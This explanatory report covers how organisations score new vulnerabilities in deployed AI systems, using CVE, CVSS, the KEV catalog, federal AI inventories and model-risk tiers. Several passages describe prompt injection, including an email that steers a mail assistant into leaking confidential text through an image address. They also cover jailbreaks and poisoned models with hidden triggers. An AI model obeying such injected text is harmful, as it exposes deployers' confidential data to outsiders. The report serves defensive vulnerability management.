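# Scoring newly disclosed vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems by deployment context

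## What does it mean to score a new flaw against a deployment?

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone make a computer system do what its operator did not intend. When a flaw becomes public, every organisation that may run the affected software has to check whether it does, and decide whether to fix the flaw tonight, next month or not at all. This work, which security teams call vulnerability management, now extends to AI systems such as chatbots, assistants that read company documents, and programs that write and run code.

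A deployment is an AI system as it runs in one organisation, including the model, the software around it, the instructions the organisation gave it, the tools it can use, the data it reads and the people who use it. Two companies can run the same model in deployments that have almost nothing else in common. Scoring a new flaw against a deployment means deciding how much the flaw matters there. The result may be a number, a place in a queue or a deadline for fixing the flaw. The deployment context is the set of facts that make the same flaw matter more in one deployment than in another.

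Many organisations already have some of these facts in an AI inventory, a list of their AI systems or uses. The inventory often rates each deployment's exposure and impact. Exposure is how easily an attacker's input can reach the deployment, over a network or through data. Impact is the harm that follows if someone compromises or misuses it. An organisation can sometimes score a new flaw by using these ratings to adjust its public severity, even though they were set before anyone knew of the flaw.

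### Severity and urgency

Most publicly disclosed software flaws receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2026-5027, so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. The number doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is.

That judgement usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10; in its current version, 9.0 and above counts as critical. The score people quote is nearly always the base score, which describes only the flaw's own characteristics, such as how hard the attack is and what it damages. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a reference page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." CVSS has further metrics for an organisation's particular circumstances, but NVD leaves each organisation to fill those in. NVD staff also assume the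 worst where information is missing, so a flaw that a vendor announces without any details gets a 10.0, whether or not it is that severe.

An organisation with few flaws could cope with this by fixing everything that scores high. That became much harder in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November. The public tracker CVE.ICU showed 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the year's flaws with the help of AI.

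Attackers exploit very few newly disclosed flaws. VulnCheck puts the figure at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws by mid-November. Garrity (2026) explains the calculation in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's analysis of the first half of the year. The firm divides the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in a period by the number of CVEs published in that period. The two groups overlap only in part, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after publication, so the ratio is not the chance that a given new flaw will be attacked. It has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023 because the number of published CVEs grew faster than the number of exploited flaws, which also grew. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. If the November total follows the same counting rule, well over half of the year's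 exploited flaws were listed after June.

Severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will exploit. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a count by Cisco's research unit Talos of the flaws in Microsoft's October 2026 release. The release covered 1,415 flaws, 85 of them rated critical, and attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415. A team that put other work aside to fix the critical flaws would have rushed at least 84 repairs for flaws that nobody was known to be attacking.

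Defenders usually check for known attacks in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021 along with repair deadlines for federal agencies (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). A flaw's presence in the catalog is a strong reason to act, but its absence proves little. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to see what attackers try. Garrity saw 61 newly exploited flaws used against those machines in the first half of 2026, and only 12 were in CISA's catalog. In November, attackers targeted five flaws in OpenEMR, a widely used medical records program, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, found none of the program's flaws in the catalog in early December. VulnCheck maintains a rival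 list and has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but anyone can check the catalog's contents.

Even an organisation that knew about every attack elsewhere would still need to consider its own systems. Loughlin (2026), in *AI Didn't Break Vulnerability Management*, an opinion piece by a lawyer, imagines a healthcare organisation with two flaws. One is rated critical but affects a laboratory instrument on a separate network, where attackers have no path to it. The other is rated only moderate but lets people bypass the login of a patient portal on the open internet. The portal flaw should be fixed first. Loughlin admits that this reasoning can become an excuse for putting off repairs indefinitely, and says organisations need clear criteria for applying it.

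Official practice has moved the same way. A June directive from CISA (2026) tells federal agencies to prioritise flaws by four facts: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. An older, similar method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree. The analyst answers a few questions about the flaw and the organisation, and the answers lead to an action, such as "track" or "act", instead of a number as in CVSS.

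### Three deployments of one model

Loughlin's laboratory instrument is an easy case because the separate network blocks attackers from reaching any flaw in the machine. AI systems seldom have a single barrier like that, because of how they take in text and act on it.

A language model receives and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act through tools. The model writes a request in a set format, for instance to search a mailbox or run a command, and the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Tool access means the actions and permissions that a deployment gives its model.

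Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as instructions. It is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any document it opens as one stretch of text, and can distinguish instructions from other text only through its training. The injection is indirect when it arrives in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker may never have accessed the system. A data pathway is any route by which content enters or leaves the system.

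Suppose one company runs the same version of the same model in three places.

| Deployment | Who can address it | What else the model reads | What its tools can do | Ratings on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help bot | Any visitor to the company's website | Help pages the company wrote | Nothing; it has no tools | Exposure high, impact low |
| Mail assistant | Staff who have signed in | Staff mail, including mail from outsiders, and shared documents | Search and open mail and documents, save draft replies; an employee must press send | Exposure low, impact high |
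| Coding agent | The company's developers | Source code, outside software packages, bug reports from customers | Change files, run commands and download packages on a development machine | Exposure low, impact high |

The deployments and their ratings are invented, but a sensible person might choose the same ratings. The exposure ratings are based on who can open the system and type into it.

### Three kinds of flaw

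*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems that use large language models, defines such a system as a set of software components that put a model to work: the user interface, databases, modules that process input and output, and the model itself. According to the review, these systems inherit the threats of ordinary software and add new ones "specific to the LLMs and their integration". A flaw can therefore be in the ordinary software, the model, or the integration between them, and each location calls for a different record.

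A flaw can be in the software around the model. For example, the web program that shows the help bot's chat window might mishandle a malformed message and let the sender run commands on the server. Swapping the model would not fix this. Flaws like this get CVE numbers and patches. Garrity lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products for the first half of 2026, in gateways, agents, workflow software and tools for building models. Attackers who broke into LangFlow, one of these products, stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. Neither of the two LangFlow flaws they used was in CISA's catalog when Garrity wrote.

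A flaw can also be in the behaviour of a model version. Researchers might find that one version, unlike the version before it, stops following its operator's instructions whenever a certain pattern of words appears in its input. Every deployment of that version has the weakness, whatever software surrounds it. The remedy is to switch to another version, or to filter out the pattern until one is available.

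Other flaws lie in how the model, tools and data are connected. For example, if the mail assistant's window displays images from any web address, an outsider's email could lead the model to include an image in its answer whose address contains words from a confidential document. The employee's browser would send those words to the outsider when it fetched the image. Mail search and image display both work as intended, so the company has to change how the parts are connected, either by blocking outside images or by keeping strangers' email away from a model that can open confidential files.

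These categories can overlap. The picture trick could also be classed as a model behaviour flaw, because a model that resisted every prompt injection would make it harmless. Scoring depends on where the organisation can fix the flaw, which may be in more than one place.

Nobody has a firm count of the year's AI-related flaws. Cisco Talos' *Don't Swing at Everything* (2026) found 452 AI-related CVEs by keyword search up to about the middle of the year, and another 536 after adding one product name, "openclaw", to the keywords. A search of CVE records also misses any weakness in a model's behaviour that never received a CVE number.

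### The flaw, the deployment and the pair

Scoring draws on three sets of facts. The first is about the flaw and is the same for everyone: what it allows, how hard the attack is, and whether attackers already use it. The second is about the deployment and was true before the flaw was disclosed: who uses it, what data it holds, and how much the business depends on it. The third depends on both: whether the affected part is present, whether the attacker's input can reach that part, and whether the system can carry out the harmful act. If any of these last three conditions is not met, the flaw is not urgent for that deployment, at least until someone changes the deployment.

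The model version that drops its instructions when it reads a certain pattern of words is present in all three deployments. Any visitor to the help bot can type the pattern, but the bot can only write text on that visitor's own screen. The company may be embarrassed if the visitor shares a screenshot. Strangers can't use the mail assistant, but they can email an employee, and the model will read the pattern when the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. It can then search confidential mail, though information leaves the company only if there is a way out, such as the picture display or a draft that the employee sends without reading. The coding agent can read the same pattern in a customer's bug report, and it can run commands.

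So the coding agent is the most urgent of the three and the help bot the least. The exposure ratings on file give the opposite order. They accurately show who can type into each system, but this flaw does not depend on typing. The impact ratings are more useful here because they put the help bot last, though they don't distinguish between the other two.

For the flaw in the help bot's web program, the high exposure rating is right, since only the help bot runs that program and the public can reach it. The low impact rating is misleading because it reflects only the bot's ability to talk. An attacker who runs commands on the server can do more than that, and the harm depends on what else the server holds or can connect to.

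General rules also help least with facts about how a flaw and a deployment fit together. Three of the four facts in CISA's directive describe the flaw and one, public exposure, describes the system. An agency following the directive must already know whether the affected software is present. For conventional software, it can often check by matching a product name and version number against a list, but a risky connection between a mailbox, a model and a picture display has no version number to match. An organisation that lacks the answers can assume the worst, as the National Vulnerability Database does, but if it does so for every new flaw and every deployment, everything becomes urgent and it can no longer use the score to set priorities.

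Ratings on file can supply only facts about the deployment, because the people who wrote them could not have known about the flaw. These ratings can still substitute for the missing facts about how the flaw and the deployment interact when every likely attack would arrive by the same route and do the same kind of damage, as with the instrument on its separate network. How useful they are for AI systems depends on how often this is true.

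## What does a disclosure tell the organisation that runs the system?

A deployer, the organisation that runs the system, learns about a new flaw from others. Someone finds the flaw, the vendor confirms it, a CVE record makes it public, and other bodies may add a score or a list of affected products. For ordinary software, these steps provide most of the information about the flaw itself that the deployer needs for scoring. For AI systems they often provide less, because the vendor runs the software on its own servers or nobody with authority counts the problem as a vulnerability.

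### From finder to deployer

One AI flaw that went through every step was in GitLab, where developers store code and discuss problems in entries called issues. An outsider found that prompt injection could extract the contents of a private issue and told GitLab through its bug bounty, which pays people for such reports. The public database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-3303.

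Vendors need a way to receive reports like this. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises them to publish a reporting policy and set up processes for assessing reports, fixing flaws and assigning CVE numbers. Deployers usually learn nothing at this stage, because the finder and vendor keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. GitLab's record appeared on 13 February 2025, but the year in its number suggests someone reserved the number in 2024.

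More than 530 organisations can issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and many are vendors covering their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require a record to include a product that has or may have the flaw, the type of weakness, a description and a public reference. They don't require a severity score or a list of fixed versions, though they recommend the list.

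GitLab's record goes beyond the minimum by giving three ranges of vulnerable versions and placing the flaw in CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection in a shared catalogue of weakness types. The copy in GCVE, another public database, includes CVSS entries describing the attack as possible over a network but difficult.

Enrichment means adding facts to a published record. CISA added three judgements to GitLab's record, which largely overlap with three of the four facts in its June directive. The National Vulnerability Database has traditionally added a severity score and standard product names. Scanning programs compare these names with an organisation's list of software.

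| Step | What the deployer learns | GitLab's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the vendor | Usually nothing until publication | An outsider reported it through the bug bounty |
| CVE record | Product and type of weakness; often versions and a severity score | Three version ranges; prompt injection; network attack, high difficulty |
| Enrichment | Known attacks, ease of automation, extent of damage; sometimes a score and standard product names | No known attacks; not automatable; "total" technical impact |
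| Fix | The version or change that removes the flaw | Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |

A company running GitLab could tell from its version number whether it had the flaw. It would still have to work out whether its private issues held anything sensitive, and whether strangers could write text that the model would read.

Version checks are harder when the flaw is in a component. Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE number, and the CVE Program's rules forbid a vendor that updates a faulty library inside its product from treating the update as a new vulnerability. The record may therefore name only the library, while the deployer's inventory lists the finished product. At a July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said this results in inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers, which staff have to sort out by hand (CVE Program, 2026). In January, the CVE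 Board (2026) discussed a pilot that would let vendors state in the record whether their own products have the flaw.

### Less help from the National Vulnerability Database

On 15 April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, stopped aiming to enrich every CVE (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024.

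NIST now enriches some flaws first, including those in the KEV catalog and in software it defines as critical. Other new CVEs still get an entry, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and sets no date for enriching them. It also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can email to ask it to enrich a particular record.

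This matters for AI libraries that fall outside the criteria. The database may list a new flaw in such a library without a standard product name, so a scanner that relies on those names can miss it even if the deployer's inventory lists the library correctly. The CVE record may still name the product and versions, but someone has to check it or buy a scanner that does. Known attacks on a flaw won't always move it up NIST's queue, because the KEV catalog misses some exploited flaws, as it did with the two LangFlow flaws.

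NIST has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the issuer of the CVE number has provided one, so the score a deployer sees is often the vendor's assessment of its own product. *SoK* (2026), a study of what language models can do in vulnerability research, tracked scores from a fixed set of issuers. The share of records scoring 7 or more, which CVSS calls high or critical, rose from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025 and 57% between July and October 2026. With more than half of new flaws scoring this high, a high or critical label does little to help a deployer rank them.

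The flaws may be getting worse, or similar flaws may be getting higher scores. At the CVE Program's forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that reports written with AI can overstate severity, particularly when someone asks a model for a score without making it work through the criteria. Such reports are becoming more common. *SoK* estimates that the number of CVE records crediting an AI system as finder grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026.

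### How much of the CVE list concerns AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classified about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 with a system of AI agents in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system sorted records into three groups: unrelated to AI, conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI", meaning attacks on AI itself. It then matched the last group to NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

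Only about 2,000 of the records (1.57%) concerned AI. Two thirds of these (1.05% of all records) described conventional flaws in AI software. The rest, roughly 670 records (0.52%), described adversarial flaws, and some kinds of attack in NIST's catalogue barely appeared. Disclosures of adversarial flaws increased from 2024.

The adversarial group is so small that if the system had wrongly put one in 200 of the other records there, mistakes would make up nearly the whole group. The group's low share is also poor evidence that flaws in model behaviour are rare, since it leaves out any that never received a CVE.

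An organisation that checks its AI inventory only against CVEs will find mainly vulnerabilities in the ordinary software around its models. In late November 2026, CIRCL listed just 32 records in the prompt injection class that GitLab used. The number of prompt injection CVEs is probably higher, since issuers can describe the weakness in other ways.

### When the vendor runs the software

If the mail assistant from the earlier example is a hosted service, the vendor runs it on its own servers and can repair a flaw for every customer at once. The company has nothing to install and perhaps no version number to check.

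A flaw in an AI system can get a CVE record. The CVE Program's rules forbid issuers to decide whether to assign a CVE based solely on the type of technology, and give cloud services and AI as examples. If every known product in the record exists only as a hosted service, the issuer must add a tag indicating this. The record must identify a product but doesn't have to include a version.

Vendors have some freedom in applying the rules for assigning CVEs. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers, whereas Microsoft issued one in 2025 for a flaw in its hosted assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI's approach makes sense if the purpose of a CVE is to get customers to install a fix, but the CVE Program also recommends one when anyone besides the vendor needs to assess their risk from a flaw. That includes customers whose confidential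 mail passed through a vulnerable service.

Once the vendor has fixed the mail assistant, the company mainly needs to find out whether anyone used the flaw before the fix. Staff would search the logs for messages from outsiders followed by unusual searches of confidential mail. They need to know when the flaw appeared and when it was fixed so they can search the right period. Without those dates or adequate logs, the company may have to assume that some data leaked, replace any passwords that were in the mail, and consider whom to notify.

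The company also has to check similar systems. The vendor's fix covers the mail assistant, but the coding agent reads text from strangers too and may have the same weakness. A score that measures only how soon to install a fix would rank this disclosure last, even when the investigation is urgent.

### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks usually get no CVE number, and neither do many prompt injections. This affects the response, because US federal repair deadlines apply only to flaws with a CVE number.

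Under the CVE Program's rules, the issuer whose remit fits best, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that issuer refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that body has an issuer of last resort assign the number. One such issuer is MITRE, the non-profit organisation that administers the CVE Program.

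The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. GitLab's flaw qualifies because it exposed private text. A jailbreak that makes the help bot write something offensive probably doesn't. Another rule advises against assigning CVEs for getting round "inherently imperfect detection", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A filter for malicious prompts is this kind of detection, and an issuer might treat a model's trained refusals the same way. The rules mention neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection, so issuers must decide for themselves, and if they can't reach a clear decision they should assign a CVE number.

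The Program has been working on clearer guidance. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025) heard that a working group on AI was drafting a position. The group surveyed its members on which cases deserved a CVE, and the Board's minutes describe "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection, and it told the Board that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models. The rules that took effect the following August include no specific guidance on the point.

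Vendors also decide which flaws their disclosure policies cover. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) from its CVE policy and directs people to separate channels for safety problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a flaw in a model's behaviour may not know whether the vendor accepts reports of it.

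### Should model behaviour get CVEs?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models by comparing a model to a database. If an application passes an attacker's query to a database and the database returns results as designed, the fault is in the application. Similarly, if a mail assistant's model follows instructions in a stranger's email, the fault lies with whoever gave the model both that email and access to confidential documents.

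NVIDIA proposes two tests for a model CVE: the model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users find and fix it. Susceptibility to prompt injection fails the second test because it is common to language models in general. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

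There are practical objections too. Zafran, a security company, points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that the cause may lie in the model, the data it retrieves, its tools or the service's configuration. Counting flaws is also difficult. CVE rules call for separate numbers when a vendor can fix two flaws independently, but a developer retraining a model may not know in advance whether one change will stop two jailbreaks. Strict counting could produce thousands of numbers for rewordings of the same trick, when issuers are already struggling with the volume of reports.

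NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models that an attacker has poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes their behaviour. Users can identify the affected model and stop using it. But an accidental weakness can be just as specific, like the word pattern described earlier that makes one model version stop following its instructions. A CVE would tell deployers which version to avoid, so this flaw passes NVIDIA's second test.

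It is harder to say whether it passes the first test, because the harm depends on what the deployment lets the model do. Many flaws in software libraries are also dangerous only in programs that use the library in a certain way, yet libraries routinely get CVEs. The stronger objection is that a library's behaviour can usually be checked against its documentation, while a model's developer may never have promised that the model would ignore instructions in an email. If the developer did advertise such resistance, the case for a CVE is stronger, since the Program's definition includes breaches of an "explicit or implicit security policy".

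An existing CVE rule covers products that become vulnerable by using another product's functions. If those functions can be used safely, each product that uses them unsafely gets its own CVE number; otherwise, a single number covers them all. For prompt injection, deciding that models can be used safely leads to CVEs for individual applications, as with GitLab. Deciding that they can't leads to one CVE for a weakness that nearly every deployment shares, which would not help an organisation decide what to fix first.

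*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes a similar problem in a thought experiment about assigning CVEs to machine-learning algorithms. All models that used a vulnerable algorithm would share its CVE number, and different versions would get separate numbers only if their fixes were independent.

The lack of a patch complicates publication as well. Coordinated disclosure normally keeps a flaw secret until the vendor has a fix, and participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) discussed whether this can work for AI flaws that nobody can patch. Publishing such a flaw helps attackers, but it can also help deployers, who can remove a tool or block a data source without waiting for the vendor. The same report warns that without established disclosure norms, organisations may prefer not to learn about weaknesses in their AI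 systems.

### What a better report would add

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* proposes bringing new standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program. The AI Vulnerability Database, a separate registry, is not yet an adequate substitute. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and found that it covers the development of AI systems but not their deployment.

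Other proposals concern what CVE records should contain. Maugeri recommends more detailed write-ups. At the CVE Program's forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for records to include how attackers can reach a flaw and combine it with others.

To assess an AI flaw, a deployer would need to know which model version and settings the finder tested, and how often the attack worked over repeated attempts. The disclosure should also describe how the attacker's text entered the system and which tools or data the attack needed to do harm. If an attack needed a tool that sends mail or runs commands, the company could rule out its help bot, which has no tools. It could then check whether the mail assistant and the coding agent use the affected model version and accept text by the same route.

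## What do AI inventories and their ratings record?

An organisation can use a disclosure that names the affected model version, the attacker's route in and the tools an attack needs only if it knows the same facts about its own systems. The AI inventory is the obvious place to look them up. Most companies keep their inventories private, but US federal agencies must publish most of theirs and the form they fill in is also public, so the federal inventory is the best example of what these records contain.

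An executive order introduced the inventory requirement in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, decides what agencies must report. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), each entry describes a use case, a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI for its work. A use case can involve several models, and one product can serve many use cases, so a use case is not quite the same as a deployment.

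The inventory also covers much more than chatbots and agents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 11 agencies listed 1,110 uses in 2024. Only 282, up from 32 a year earlier, were generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The rest included older kinds of AI, such as image recognition and statistical prediction, which many flaws in language models would not affect.

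For 2025, agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases and classed 445 of them as high-impact, a status that triggers extra safeguards. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

Government Executive reports that the federal AI inventory has grown 105% since 2024, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a Brookings analysis, reports 69%. The difference comes from the 2024 total. Government Executive starts from 1,757, the count in OMB's first release of the 2024 data. Agencies kept sending entries after that, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* gives 2,133 as of 23 January 2025. The later count is more complete, so 69% is the better figure.

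Some of that growth is only a change in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. It had started listing research projects it had previously left out.

### Which fields help to score a flaw

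OMB's form has 32 fields. Nine of them apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Many of the others explain the system to the public, such as the problem it should solve and the benefits the agency expects. A security team with a new flaw to score would get most from these:

| Field | Use when a new flaw appears | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, or in-house development | Finds systems that may contain the affected product | No version, and no name for the model inside the product |
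| Authorization to operate, with the system's name | Leads to the security file for that system | Covers the whole system, which may be much larger than the AI part |
| Personal data held by the agency | Suggests harm to people if data leaks | Misses other secrets, such as passwords and source code |
| High-impact status | Suggests harm to people if the output is wrong | Says little about what an attacker could reach |
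| Stage of development | Separates running systems from planned and retired ones | A system under test may already hold real data |
| Training data | Helps if someone has poisoned a known dataset | Doesn't cover the data the system reads in daily use |
| Contact address | Shows whom to ask | The public version may give only a general address |

An authorization to operate is a senior official's formal decision, made after a security assessment, to accept the risk of running an information system. The assessment normally produces a description of the system's parts and connections, so this field can lead readers to facts that the AI inventory lacks. Brookings found that people who work in technology complain about the timing of these assessments. Each assessment describes the system at a single moment, and usually only a major change prompts a new one. Replacing the model behind a vendor's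 hosted assistant may not trigger a new assessment.

A team can use the vendor field to make an initial list of systems. Government Executive counted 102 use cases that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that mention Anthropic's Claude. But an assistant from one company may contain a model from another, so a search for the model's maker can miss the assistant. Agencies also leave many answers out. Brookings found that only about 1,600 of the 3,611 entries gave any details of how the agency had obtained or developed the system.

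None of the 32 fields covers the model's version, the tools and permissions the system has, where its input comes from, or whether an outsider can reach it over a network. An agency needs to know about public exposure to follow CISA's June directive, but it must record that information elsewhere. Staff could mention a tool or data source in the free-text description of the system's outputs, but the form includes no prompt to do so.

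Suppose an agency ran the help bot, mail assistant and coding agent from the earlier example and gave each a full entry. All three entries would show the same vendor, a valid authorization and a deployed status. The mail assistant's entry would differ from the others because staff mail contains personal data. The entries for the help bot and the coding agent could be identical if the agent's source code and bug reports contained no personal data, even though only the coding agent can run commands.

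OMB designed the form for public accountability, and a published list of every system's permissions and network connections would help attackers. An agency can keep a fuller record for its own use. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, requires staff to document the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and the data it uses before a system goes into operation. An AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components, could also supply some of the missing facts.

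### Common tools without entries of their own

OMB considers it impractical to require a separate entry for every commercial AI product. It lists 20 widespread uses that an agency may report once for all its offices. They include generating code, sorting incoming email, writing first drafts and searching agency information. A high-impact use still needs its own entry.

The mail assistant matches several items on the list, and the coding agent matches "generating code". The help bot, which answers questions from the public, matches none of them, so it needs its own entry. An agency that used collective reporting wherever it could would therefore have a detailed entry only for the help bot. Yet for the word-pattern flaw described earlier, the help bot was the least urgent of the three and the coding agent the most urgent.

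OMB defines the 20 uses by task, but systems that do the same task can have very different powers. "Generating code" describes both a feature that suggests the next line to a programmer and an agent that downloads software and runs it. A careful agency might decide that an agent that runs commands does more than generate code and list it separately, and OMB tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure. The 20 uses also include managing security controls with AI, where a compromised system could weaken the protection of other systems.

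Much of the government's staff also encounters AI through these uses. According to FedScoop, OMB deputy director Eric Ueland said that more than three quarters of the largest civilian and military departments and agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Some agencies have partly filled the gap by publishing a separate list of the commercial products they use. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has separate files for individual and consolidated uses, so anyone searching for an affected product would have to check both.

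### What high-impact status measures

OMB's April 2025 memorandum, as quoted in Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*, defines an AI use as high-impact when its "output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems, assess their effects and monitor them, among other safeguards.

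The status therefore depends on what officials do with the output. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM, the government's personnel office, takes the view that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI's work. It adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a system, because the official has to supply the justification for the decision.

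This makes sense as a test of whether a person gets a fair decision, but it can mislead a security team. An official who checks a draft letter doesn't see which files the model opened while writing it, or whether it sent their contents elsewhere. Review can make a system less risky for the people it affects without changing an attacker's opportunities.

High-impact status is more useful for flaws that corrupt a system's output. If an attacker could alter a system's summaries of patients' records, a doctor might act on false information. In this case, the label correctly indicates the potential for serious harm, even if the system holds little data worth stealing.

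Agencies apply the "high-impact" label inconsistently. Brookings found that two Department of Justice offices had listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one office called it high-impact. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection also differed on similar cases. The former removed the label when an output was not the principal basis for a decision, while the latter kept it for uses where the output was not the sole basis.

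The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 AI uses, two of them high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of OMB's data. Veterans Affairs reported 367 uses, 215 of them high-impact. Some of the difference is probably real, since Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, but two out of 447 is low for a department responsible for public health.

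The label can also change without any change to the system. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that lost their risk designation after the definition changed. For over half of these, the agency explained that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Another 110 entries in 2025 are in a new category for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has judged not to be.

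In April 2026, agencies had to apply the required safeguards to high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies revised their inventories around that time, and some removed high-impact labels. The revisions may have been correct, but the label means extra work for agencies, so they have a reason to interpret it narrowly. A security team that treats "not high-impact" as "low impact" includes any such narrow interpretation in its own scores.

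### Security categories

Federal agencies have another rating that fits vulnerability scoring better. Under FIPS 199, a 2004 NIST standard, an agency judges how much harm would follow if an information system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone sees information they shouldn't, integrity when someone improperly changes or destroys it, and availability when people can't use the system or its information when they need to. The agency rates the potential harm from each loss as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic).

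These ratings describe what happens when security fails, regardless of how officials use the system's output. They are most useful when kept separate, since a flaw that leaks documents, for example, makes the confidentiality rating matter most. An agency normally gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings, but this overall rating doesn't show which of the three determined it. An emergency alert service might be rated high overall because people depend on it during a disaster, even though it contains nothing secret.

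OMB's AI inventory form has no field for the security category. Staff have to look up the category of the information system named in the authorization field and check that it still covers everything the AI can access. If an agency adds an assistant to its mail system, the existing category probably reflects the mail's sensitivity fairly well. If someone later connects the assistant to a store of investigation files, the old category will be too low until the agency revises it.

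Neither this category nor high-impact status measures exposure. Both describe possible harm, and neither indicates whether an attacker can get in.

### Model tiers in banks

For many years, banks have kept inventories of models, mainly statistical ones such as those that predict which borrowers will default. They usually sort the models into tiers so that the most important ones get the closest checks.

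Three US regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk management in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. It bases a model's materiality on its purpose and exposure. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the affected portfolio.

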